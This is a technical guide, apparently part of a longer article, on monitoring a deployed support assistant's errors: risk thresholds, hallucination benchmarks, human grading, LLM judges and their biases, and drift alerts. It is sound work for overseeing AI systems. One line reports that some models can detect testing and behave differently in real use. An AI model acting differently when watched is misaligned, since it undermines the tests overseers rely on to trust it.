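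Newer methods handle such losses, but they allow some excess over the limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a general bound in which this excess is of the order of √(log m ÷ n), where m is the number of thresholds considered and n is the number of cases. For 100 thresholds and 2,000 cases, the excess is about five percentage points, which makes the bound useless for a 1% limit.

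In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) gets a tighter result by measuring how stable the threshold is. The company ranks the labeled answers by score, removes one case at a time and records the largest number of places the threshold moves. With 2,000 cases and a 1% limit, each place adds about 0.1 percentage points. If the threshold typically moves by up to five places, the company should aim for roughly 0.5% to be sure of staying within the 1% limit.

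#### Why drift voids the guarantee

Drift breaks the first assumption, because the new requests no longer come from the same mix as the labeled ones. Suppose questions about a new product grow to a tenth of the traffic, and 8% of the answers to them are wrong but score above the threshold. Wrong answers shown to users then rise from 0.95% of requests to about 1.7% with the same threshold. As with recalibrated scores, the remedy is a fresh labeled sample, but the calculation doesn't detect drift, so the company needs separate tests for it.

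*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that change, for instance by giving more weight to recent cases. But the guarantee weakens the more the data have changed, and the company usually doesn't know how much they have.

### The model's own refusal to guess

The software should log a reply such as "I can't find the return limit for sale items" as a very low confidence score and pass the question on as it would for any other low-confidence answer. This signal is less useful if the model often guesses instead of giving such replies.

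AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how it works. Each model gets difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without documents or tools, and an instruction to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is:

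incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get fully right, not among all its answers.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis. The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting also matters. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort, compared with the 11% given for high effort.

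A lower rate doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and has a rate of 59% gives 177 wrong answers (59% of the other 300), while one that gets 400 right and has a rate of 35% gives 210 (35% of the other 600). This matters when interpreting the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2.

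Comparisons over time need care too. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so the 51% and the later 59% come from different tests.

The support assistant can read help pages, so these rates don't predict how often it will guess about returns. The company can measure that by writing 200 plausible questions that its help pages don't answer and counting how often the assistant answers anyway. If it invents an answer to 120 of them, a refusal is still worth acting on, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the help pages contain the answer.

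### Errors that pass the threshold

In the example with 10% flagged, 400 wrong answers a day score above the threshold and reach customers unchecked. The answer that gave the wrong return limit, which scored 0.93, would have been among them. A threshold of 0.95 would have caught it but, based on the recalibration table, would have meant reviewing a quarter of all answers, or 12,500 a day.

Agents make the problem worse because errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose the assistant handles a refund in ten steps, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If the company flags the lowest-scoring 10% of steps and reviewers fix every error they find there, the chance of an error per step falls to 0.8%. About 7.7% of refunds still contain an error, and 65% have to stop for a person because at least one step is flagged.

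In practice, errors at different steps are rarely independent. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that when one part of a multi-step system is overconfident, its mistakes pass directly into the next steps. If the assistant looks up the wrong order with high confidence, every later step may be correct for that order and get a high confidence score. It is therefore usually better to put the strictest check just before the step that can't be undone, here the payment, and have the reviewer compare the amount with the original order.

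### Reviewers who approve by habit

A reviewer who handles 20 flagged answers an hour will find two or three with serious errors. The rest are fine, so reviewers may be tempted to skim and click "approve." Chatrath and colleagues assume, but didn't measure, that reviewers get 90% of cases right. They calculate how low this accuracy could fall before each agent missed the target. The limit was 66% for GPT-5.5 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so Luna would have missed the target if reviewers were only slightly less accurate than assumed.

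People who review an AI system's answers may miss its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can strongly sway a specialist, but it did not test whether people become less careful after months of routine approvals.

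If reviewers in the support example correct only half of the errors they see, 700 errors a day still reach customers, and the break-even chance of error rises from 4.2% to 7.5%. The second 2,500 flagged answers, of which 6.8% are wrong, would no longer be worth reviewing. The company should measure how many errors its reviewers correct, for example by mixing known wrong answers into the queue. It can also ask reviewers to look up the return limit before they see the assistant's answer, which makes it harder to approve the answer without checking it.

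### Showing scores to users

People adjust their trust to how confident a model sounds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, summarizing earlier studies, write that users are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. In one study they cite, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but," people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but," had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

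Confidence numbers may help users less than words do. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence led people to rely on it more when it was more certain, but didn't make their final predictions significantly more accurate. For that, the researchers suggest, people also need knowledge that the model lacks, which most customers asking about a return limit don't have.

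Showing a confidence score would have done harm in the sale jacket case, because "93% confident" beside the wrong return limit would have given the customer another reason to believe it. If the company instead puts a warning on the lowest-scoring 10% of answers, 88% of the warnings will be on answers with nothing seriously wrong, and the other 400 errors will have no warning, which customers may take as a sign that those answers are safe. A more useful warning names the uncertain detail and gives the customer a way to check it, such as "Sale items may have a shorter return limit. Please check the date on your order page."

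## Grading a sample of live answers

A company that reads only low-scoring answers won't notice if serious errors that score above the threshold rise from 400 to 800 a day. Complaints may reveal some of them, but often weeks later. The company therefore has to check a sample of live answers, including high-scoring ones, to find out whether they are right.

Tests before release can't replace grading live answers. Rao and colleagues point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and that some models can detect when someone is testing them and so may behave differently in real use.

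### Drawing the sample

The error rate in a random sample is a fair estimate of the error rate across all traffic, but 1,000 random answers contain only about 20 serious errors, which is not many to learn from. The team can add an enriched sample of riskier answers, such as those that have low confidence scores, involve large refunds or concern a new product.

Suppose people grade 500 answers from the lowest-scoring tenth and 500 from the rest:

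| Group | Answers per day | Graded | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 60 | 12% | 600 |
| Other 90% | 45,000 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 360 |

Dividing all 64 errors by 1,000 would give a rate of 6.4%, more than three times the true one. The team has to weight each group by its share of the traffic:

0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 0.8% = 1.9%

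Each error stands for 90 answers in the larger group and 10 in the risky group. If people had graded only 50 answers from the larger group, a single error would have stood for 900 answers and added 1.8 percentage points to the estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in tests of models that write code. Some weighted estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because one rare failure determined the whole estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the weights by always mixing ordinary cases into the risky sample.

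The best split of 1,000 answers for estimating the overall rate here is about 280 from the risky tenth and 720 from the rest. This is as precise as grading 1,430 random answers. A team that mainly wants to find errors to fix should take more from the risky group, but it still needs to grade some of the others. For example, the answer with the wrong return limit scored 0.93 and involved no refund, so it would have been in the larger group.

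### How many answers to grade

For a random sample, the number of answers needed to notice a rise in the error rate is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

p₀ is the usual error rate, and p₁ is the higher rate the team wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of detecting a change when the error rate hasn't changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a rise from p₀ to p₁. For a rise from 2% to 3%, n is about 1,750.

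| Rise in error rate | Answers to grade | Time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 6,600 | 330 hours |
| 2% to 3% | 1,750 | 87 hours |
| 2% to 4% | 480 | 24 hours |

These figures assume that the team already knows the usual rate is 2%. If it has to estimate the rate in both an earlier and a later week, it needs about 3,800 answers from each. They also apply to the traffic as a whole. If an update harms only German answers, which make up 5% of traffic, a sample of 1,750 contains fewer than 90 of them.

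### Writing a guide and comparing graders

Graders need a written guide, or each will apply their own standard. For the support assistant, the guide should define a serious error and identify the source to check answers against. For return limits, that source is the policy itself, not the page the assistant retrieved. The guide should also cover answers that are correct but incomplete, and let graders mark "can't tell." Graders shouldn't see the confidence score, because it might sway them.

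Two people should grade some of the same answers independently. Suppose each marks 20 out of 1,000 as seriously wrong, but only 12 are the same. They agree on 98.4% of the answers, which sounds excellent until one considers that two people who each picked 20 answers at random would agree on about 96.1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.984 − 0.961) ÷ (1 − 0.961) = 0.59

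A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the error rate is 1.2% if both graders must object to an answer and 2.8% if one objection is enough. Grading more answers won't narrow that range. A new, stricter grader could easily make the error rate appear to rise from 2% to 3%.

A clear rubric can greatly improve agreement between graders. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people used the same rubric to label 1,000 responses to requests that tested research-integrity norms, and any two of them agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of the responses (kappa 0.85 to 0.89). The task in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, was more open-ended. Two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers, choosing the better answer or a tie, and agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs (kappa 0.48).

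But a rubric can't settle a real difference of interpretation. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners grade the same 15 Thai bar exam answers using the official grading rules and a model answer. Their agreement was only 0.36 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa, because one examiner read the rules differently from the other two.

Graders also make plain mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 people to check answers against long documents. Individually they were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. A grader who catches 90% of the support assistant's errors but also marks 1% of its good answers as wrong will report an error rate of 2.8% instead of the true 2%. The easiest remedy is to recheck every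 answer marked as wrong, since there are only about 28 in every 1,000 graded.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge model can grade far more answers than people can. It receives the question, the answer, the grading guide and, ideally, the current policy, and returns a verdict. Its raw count of errors is misleading, though, because it misses some and flags good answers too. In general:

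reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge catches 70% of serious errors and wrongly flags 3% of good answers. With a true error rate of 2%, it reports 0.7 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.3%. Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (4.34% − 3%) ÷ (70% − 3%) = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. The team estimates the 70% and 3% rates by running the judge on answers that people have already graded.

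The correction removes the bias but can leave a wide margin of error. Suppose 2% of a product's answers are wrong. People grade 2,000 random answers, and the team uses those grades to measure the judge's error rates, then has the judge grade a full day's traffic. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, the corrected rate has a margin of about ±1.2 percentage points, while the error rate from the 2,000 human grades alone has a margin of only ±0.6. When so many answers are good, even a small uncertainty about the judge's false alarm rate makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge helps most when about half the answers are wrong, but most live products have a far lower error rate.

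A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same data. It starts from the human estimate and adjusts it if the judge's results suggest that the human sample was unusual:

estimate = human error rate + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the human-graded ones)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human ones, and here it would be about 0.32. Suppose people find 2.4% of a sample wrong, and the judge flags 5.0% of that sample but 4.3% of all answers. The difference between the judge's two rates is 0.7 points, so the estimate is 2.4% − 0.32 × 0.7% = 2.2%. Using this judge improves the estimate as much as having about 27% more human grades would. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, PPI++ needs human grades from the same mix of traffic as the answers whose error rate it estimates.

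The judge is more useful for detecting changes in the error rate. If the true rate rises from 2% to 3%, the judge's reported rate rises from 4.3% to 5.0%. With 50,000 graded answers a day, the reported rate varies by chance by only about ±0.2 points, so the rise would be visible within a day. This works only if the judge's own error rates stay the same.

#### A false regression

Suppose the provider updates the judge model, and it now wrongly flags 5% of good answers instead of 3%. The assistant is still wrong 2% of the time, but the judge flags 0.7 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.3% of answers. The old correction turns this into (6.3% − 3%) ÷ 67% = 4.9%. The estimated error rate has more than doubled, so the team may spend days looking for a fault in the assistant or undo a harmless change to it.

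People can check this in about 12 hours by grading about 250 random answers, which is enough to distinguish a true rate of 4.9% from 2%. To prevent the mistake, the team should pin the judge to a fixed version if the provider allows it, and keep a set of human-graded answers on which to rerun the judge whenever it or its prompt changes. That set has to be large. In 1,000 good answers, the old judge would flag about 30 and the new one about 50, but in 100 good answers they would flag about three and five, a difference that could be due to chance.

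A fixed set can't reveal a problem that comes from a change in the assistant. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from a difficult exam-style test. On biology, the gaps between the two judges' detection and false alarm rates were 38 and 53 percentage points for Qwen's answers, but 9 and 18 points for Gemma's. A judge that guessed at random would have a gap of 0. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Both margins of error excluded the true difference.

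So if the support company switches the assistant to another model, it needs new human grades of that model's answers, even if the judge stays the same. In Fiedler's test, PPI++ with separate human grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overestimated the lead at about 14 points.

### What studies of judges have found

#### Agreement with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Agreement rates like these are hard to apply to a product with few errors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge caught 97% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the right ones, some of them for not being specific enough. As a result, it reported an error rate of 38%, while the human raters found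 28%. A judge with the same detection and false alarm rates would mark 17% of the support assistant's answers as wrong, when 2% actually are.

Agreement also depends on who the human graders are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with scores from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. In the healthcare review, one judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The support company should therefore compare its judge with graders who apply the company's own guide, and report who those graders were.

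Teams should grade the assistant's answers rather than examples written by staff. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, a judge's marks for whether the result was correct correlated at 0.76 with expert marks on human-written solutions, but at 0.62 on model-written ones.

#### Preference for a judge's own model family

A judge may favor text like its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. A strong model will rank its own answers highly even if it is unbiased, so the study compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of that answer. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94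 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Showing the judges the models' names reduced the bias only slightly.

Models used as judges can also favor answers from other models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models, with no model judging its own text. Support for each family's answers was between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points higher among judges from that family than among judges from the other families.

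The pattern is less consistent when judges give marks, which are closer to what a monitoring team needs than ranks are. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, even though it ranked them higher. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong sign that judges were lenient about safety failures by models from their own family. Of 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favored their own answers, nine marked them down and three did neither. Choosing a judge from another family is a sensible precaution, but the company still has to measure that judge's errors.

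#### Preference for length and formatting

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. When the team set a fixed length for the summaries, the typical difference in length fell from about 13 words to one, and the slightly longer summary won 57%. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking.

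Longer answers may sometimes be better, so Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five AI judges on pairs in which one answer was nearly three times as long as the other but shouldn't have won. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini 2.5 models preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Formatting had a larger effect. On 30 pairs with the same content, four of the five judges chose the version with markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points) 73% to 97% of the time, while two human graders chose it 57% of the time on average.

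An edit to the system prompt that makes answers longer or neater could lower the judge's reported error rate without preventing any errors. The team can test for this by adding polite filler and bullet points to 100 answers that people have marked as wrong, then counting how many the judge now accepts.

#### Questions the judge can't answer

Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that such judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. Fiedler's judges were also especially poor at recognizing Gemma's wrong biology answers. A judge that has never seen the company's return policy has no reason to reject a 60-day limit, which is common enough among shops.

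Giving the judge the right answer helps, but if that reference is incomplete, the judge may reject correct answers that are missing from it. Averaging several judges won't remove an error they share. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies cases in which a judge's own knowledge interferes with grading against the reference. At the support company, this could happen if a policy changes and the judge still relies on the old one. The company can test for this by asking the judge 200 customer questions without the policy pages, then comparing the judge's detection rate on the questions it got right with its rate on the ones it got wrong.

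### Checking answers against their sources

A source check is a narrower kind of grading that tests whether the documents the assistant received support its answer. The checker splits the answer into sentences or claims, compares each with the documents, and labels each one as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. One contradicted or unmentioned claim usually gets the whole answer flagged. The checker can be a general judge model or a smaller model trained for the job. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes two trained checkers: LettuceDetect, which marks individual unsupported tokens, and MiniCheck, which tests whole claims.

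Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues compared several methods on sets of answers with known errors. The table shows results for a judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a small model trained on each set:

| Test set | Judge: detection rate | Judge: precision | Trained checker: detection rate | Trained checker: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (errors made to order) | 87% | 78% | 99% | 100% |
| RAGTruth (natural errors) | 86% | 48% | 70% | 64% |
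| TRIVIA+ (natural errors, longer documents) | 82% | 60% | 77% | 58% |

The trained checker was almost perfect on errors that researchers had told a model to make, but much worse on errors that models made unprompted. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless it was measured on unprompted errors. All the methods also did worse when the documents were longer than 5,000 characters.

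The judge's precision would be far lower on live traffic. About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ contain an error, and the judge's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the good ones. If it performed the same way on the support assistant's answers, it would flag about 15,000 a day, and only about 5% of those would be seriously wrong. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and the judge dates from 2024. But the company should measure the false alarm rate on its own answers before it relies on such a check.

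Checking answers against tool results is newer. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) trained a small model to mark the exact words in an answer that documents, code or tool output didn't support. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.69 out of 1 overall and 0.60 on answers from coding agents. The score for coding agents was lower partly because the agents sometimes misunderstood what the user wanted, and comparing an answer with its sources may not reveal that kind of error.

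*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) explains that such checks measure whether the given evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The answer with the 60-day return limit would therefore have passed, unless the checker compared it with the current policy.

### When people need to do the grading

People have to grade enough answers to measure the judge's error rates, and repeat the measurement when the judge, the assistant's model or the mix of questions changes. They should also confirm any sudden change in the judge's reported rate before anyone makes an expensive decision based on it. Rao and colleagues include the broader question of how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring in their list of open questions.

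Human grading matters most where mistakes have serious consequences and the right answer takes expertise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and another model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. But experts may also disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared the same pairs of research reports agreed with each other 58% of the time and with a model judge 68% of the time. The difference may be due to chance because there were only ten pairs, but it is not clear that replacing the judge with a single expert would have improved the grades.

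For questions with no agreed answer, such as "which plan would suit me?", graders can still check facts such as the price, the contract length and whether the plan is available at the customer's address. Where graders still disagree, the company should report the error rate as a range. If they find 35 clear errors in 1,750 answers and can't agree on another 20, the error rate is between 2.0% and 3.1%. The sample was large enough to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, but the graders' disagreement is about as large as that rise and could hide it.

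## Setting alerts for changes in traffic and output

Graders need hours or days to measure an error rate, and they read only a small part of the traffic. Software can measure simpler things about every answer within minutes, such as its length or whether a tool failed, and alert the team when one of these measurements moves outside its normal range. An alert identifies a change that someone should look into, but it doesn't show that any answer is wrong.

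### Metrics worth watching

| Metric | Fault it can reveal | Harmless reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | A bad prompt edit, a model that repeats itself | Simpler or harder questions |
| Refusal rate | An overly strict filter, missing help pages | More requests the assistant should decline |
| Unexpected characters or languages | A fault in the servers that generate text | Customers who switch language mid-chat |
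| Broken formats | A new model version that writes data differently | Almost none |
| Tool errors | A failing order system | Planned maintenance |
| Retries | Timeouts, answers that fail a check | A busy hour |
| Empty searches | A broken search index | Questions about something the company doesn't sell |
| Mean confidence | A changed model or scorer, unfamiliar questions | A harder mix of questions |
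| Graded error rate | Any loss of accuracy that graders can recognize | A new grader or judge model |

Some of these measures need careful definitions. A program that counts refusals by looking for "I can't help with that" will count almost none if a new model writes "I'm unable to assist". Averages can also hide a fault. If half the answers shrink from 90 tokens to 20 and the other half grow to 160, the mean length is still 90. The team should also track the share of answers under 20 tokens and the share that reach the 400-token limit.

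Unexpected characters are easy to count and rarely appear unless something is wrong. One of the bugs described in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the company has since added a test for this to its release process. *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, the OWASP draft, adds another signal, the ratio of output tokens to input tokens, which jumps when short questions start producing very long answers.

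### Setting a baseline

The support assistant might get 3,500 questions an hour on Monday morning and 400 on Sunday night, and the Sunday questions may differ in kind. Alerts based on a single weekly average would go off falsely every weekend. It's better to compare Monday from 10:00 to 11:00 with the same hour on earlier Mondays.

Suppose the refusal rates for that hour on the last eight Mondays were 4.1%, 3.6%, 4.5%, 3.9%, 9.7%, 3.7%, 4.4% and 4.1%. The 9.7% came from a search outage. With the outage included, the mean is 4.8% and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is 2.0 points, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean would be 10.8%. Without the outage, the limit would be 5.1%. With the old outage in the baseline, a new incident of the same size would not trigger an alert, so the team should remove known incidents from its baselines.

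Eight values give only a rough standard deviation. A team can keep a separate mean for each of the 168 hours of the week but estimate the standard deviation from groups of similar hours, such as all weekday mornings. Public holidays and sales need their own comparison, for example with the same sale last year, which is possible if the company keeps metadata for 13 months.

A release can make the old baseline obsolete immediately. The safest approach is to give the new version to a random 5% of customers for a day and compare it with the old version over the same hours, so that both get the same mix of questions. The new version will give about 2,500 answers in that time, enough to make a rise in refusals from 4% to 6% obvious. If the team accepts the new level, it starts a new baseline and keeps the old one on file. The OWASP draft likewise requires teams to document their baselines, put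 them under version control and review them.

### Testing for a change

#### A fixed limit

The simplest test measures how many standard deviations a new value x is from the baseline mean μ:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

The software raises an alert if z is above 3 or below −3. If the metric follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), about one in 370 values crosses one of these limits by chance.

Some limits don't need a baseline. Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert from a Microsoft monitor that opens a high-severity incident whenever more than 4% of a service's calls fail within 60 minutes. A fixed limit like this suits failed calls, which are bad at any hour, but would suit refusals less well, because a refusal rate that is normal on Sunday night might be a bad sign on Monday morning.

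#### Cumulative sums

A fixed limit is slow to detect a small, lasting change because it judges each value alone. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations:

C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

The software raises an alert when the sum C exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k pulls the sum back toward zero when nothing has changed. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects decreases.

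Suppose a prompt edit raises refusals slightly, and the next eight hourly z values are 0.4, 1.3, 0.9, 1.8, 1.1, 1.6, 0.7 and 1.9. None comes close to 3, but the running CUSUM total goes 0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.5, 3.1, 4.2, 4.4 and 5.8, which triggers an alert in the eighth hour.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, gives the average number of values each method needs. The last column is for an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which adds 40% of the newest value to 60% of the previous average.

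| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Fixed limit at 3 | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

For a metric measured hourly, a fixed limit would take almost two days to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while CUSUM would take about ten hours. SAS's software manual *XCHART Statement* quotes a 1976 paper by Lucas that gives a similar ratio, "about four times as fast." The fixed limit is slightly faster for large shifts, so many teams run both. The EWMA in the table is a reasonable compromise for a team that wants only one.

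The textbook also describes restarting the sum at h ÷ 2 instead of 0 after a repair. If a one-standard-deviation shift remains, CUSUM then detects it in about six values instead of ten. False alarms become only slightly more common, at one in 430 values.

All these figures assume that values are independent and follow a normal distribution. Answer lengths don't follow a normal distribution, because a few answers are very long. In a simulation by the statistics software company SigmaXL, strongly skewed data produced a false CUSUM alarm every 161 values instead of every 370. A fixed limit can do worse, giving a false alarm about every 55 values for an exponential distribution, which is equally skewed. Using hourly averages or the logarithm of the length reduces this problem.

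#### The population stability index

Some data come in categories, such as the topic of a question or the language of an answer. The population stability index (PSI) compares each category's share now, a, with its baseline share, b:

PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a ÷ b)

Here is the calculation for the support company after it launches a new product:

| Topic | Baseline | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
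| Orders | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| Refunds | 29% | 27% | 0.001 |
| Accounts | 20% | 18% | 0.002 |
| New product | 1% | 10% | 0.207 |

The total PSI is about 0.22, which is a moderate shift by a rule of thumb from credit scoring, where values below 0.1 are minor and values above 0.25 are large. The individual contributions are often more useful than the total, and here the new product accounts for almost all of the shift.

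The rule of thumb ignores sample size. With 50 topics and 500 questions, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.1. The formula also fails when a category is empty in one period, so teams usually merge rare categories or add a small number to each share.

#### Comparing the meaning of texts

Categories can't reveal a topic that nobody has defined. For this, a team can use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The team takes, say, 500 questions from a normal week and 500 from this week, and calculates the energy distance between the two groups:

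E = 2 × (average distance between groups) − (average distance within group A) − (average distance within group B)

To check whether E is larger than chance would produce, the software pools all 1,000 questions, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates E. It repeats this perhaps 999 times. If only five of the random splits give an E as large as the real one, the difference is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

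With enough data, though, this test will detect a difference between almost any two weeks, because customers never ask exactly the same things. The team should therefore compare E with its usual size between consecutive weeks. If E is unusually large, someone has to read a few dozen of the most unusual questions to learn what changed.

A simpler option for single numbers such as answer length is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, the gap could be the difference between two weeks in the share of answers under 50 tokens. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the test on simple features of generated text to detect when someone has modified a model.

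### False alarms from many metrics

The support company could have 200 metrics, for example ten measures for each of 20 servers. Hourly checks would total 4,800 a day. With limits set at three standard deviations, 0.27% of these checks cross a limit by chance, which is about 13 false alarms a day. These false alarms will often come in bunches because answer length, cost and response time tend to rise together.

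Raising the limit to 4.2 standard deviations reduces this to about one false alarm a week, but a real shift of three standard deviations would then take almost nine hours to trigger an alert instead of two. Requiring two consecutive hours beyond the original limit, in the same direction, works better. If the hours are independent, false alarms fall to one every two months and the same shift takes six hours to detect. In practice, a busy hour often follows another busy hour, so false alarms will be more frequent.

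CUSUM on the same 200 metrics would give about ten false alarms a day with h = 5. Raising h to 8 cuts this to about one every two days and increases the time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift only from 10 hours to 16, a delay well worth accepting when changes are slow and small.

The easiest remedy is to run fewer checks. If a daily comparison of average answer length is enough, a team doesn't need hourly alerts for each of its 20 servers.

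### Faults in a small slice

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of traffic, the share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests that one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs affected at first, and ruins half of those answers. For the support assistant, the overall error rate becomes:

0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 50% = 2.4%

The team would have to grade about 11,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise from 2.0%, according to the sample-size formula for grading. That would take about 550 hours at three minutes per answer.

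The team can grade ten answers from the affected slice in half an hour, and will probably find about five wrong. The chance of finding at least three wrong is 94.5%, while a healthy slice would have that many in fewer than one in 1,000 samples of ten.

It is hard to know which slice to check. If the company has 50 servers and the fault is on one of them, grading ten answers from each takes 25 hours, far less than 550 hours. There is about a 4% chance that at least one healthy server will look faulty, but grading ten more answers from that server would usually show that it is healthy.

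The number of slices grows quickly when a team combines properties. Twenty servers, ten languages and three model versions make 600 slices, with an average of 83 questions a day in each. Most would be too small to test, and testing so many would produce more false alarms. Teams should start with the properties that their own changes affect, such as model version, prompt version, server and route, and add language because models' abilities vary widely between languages. Software can check simple metrics, such as the share of answers with broken formatting, in every slice, and people can grade answers from the few slices that look odd.

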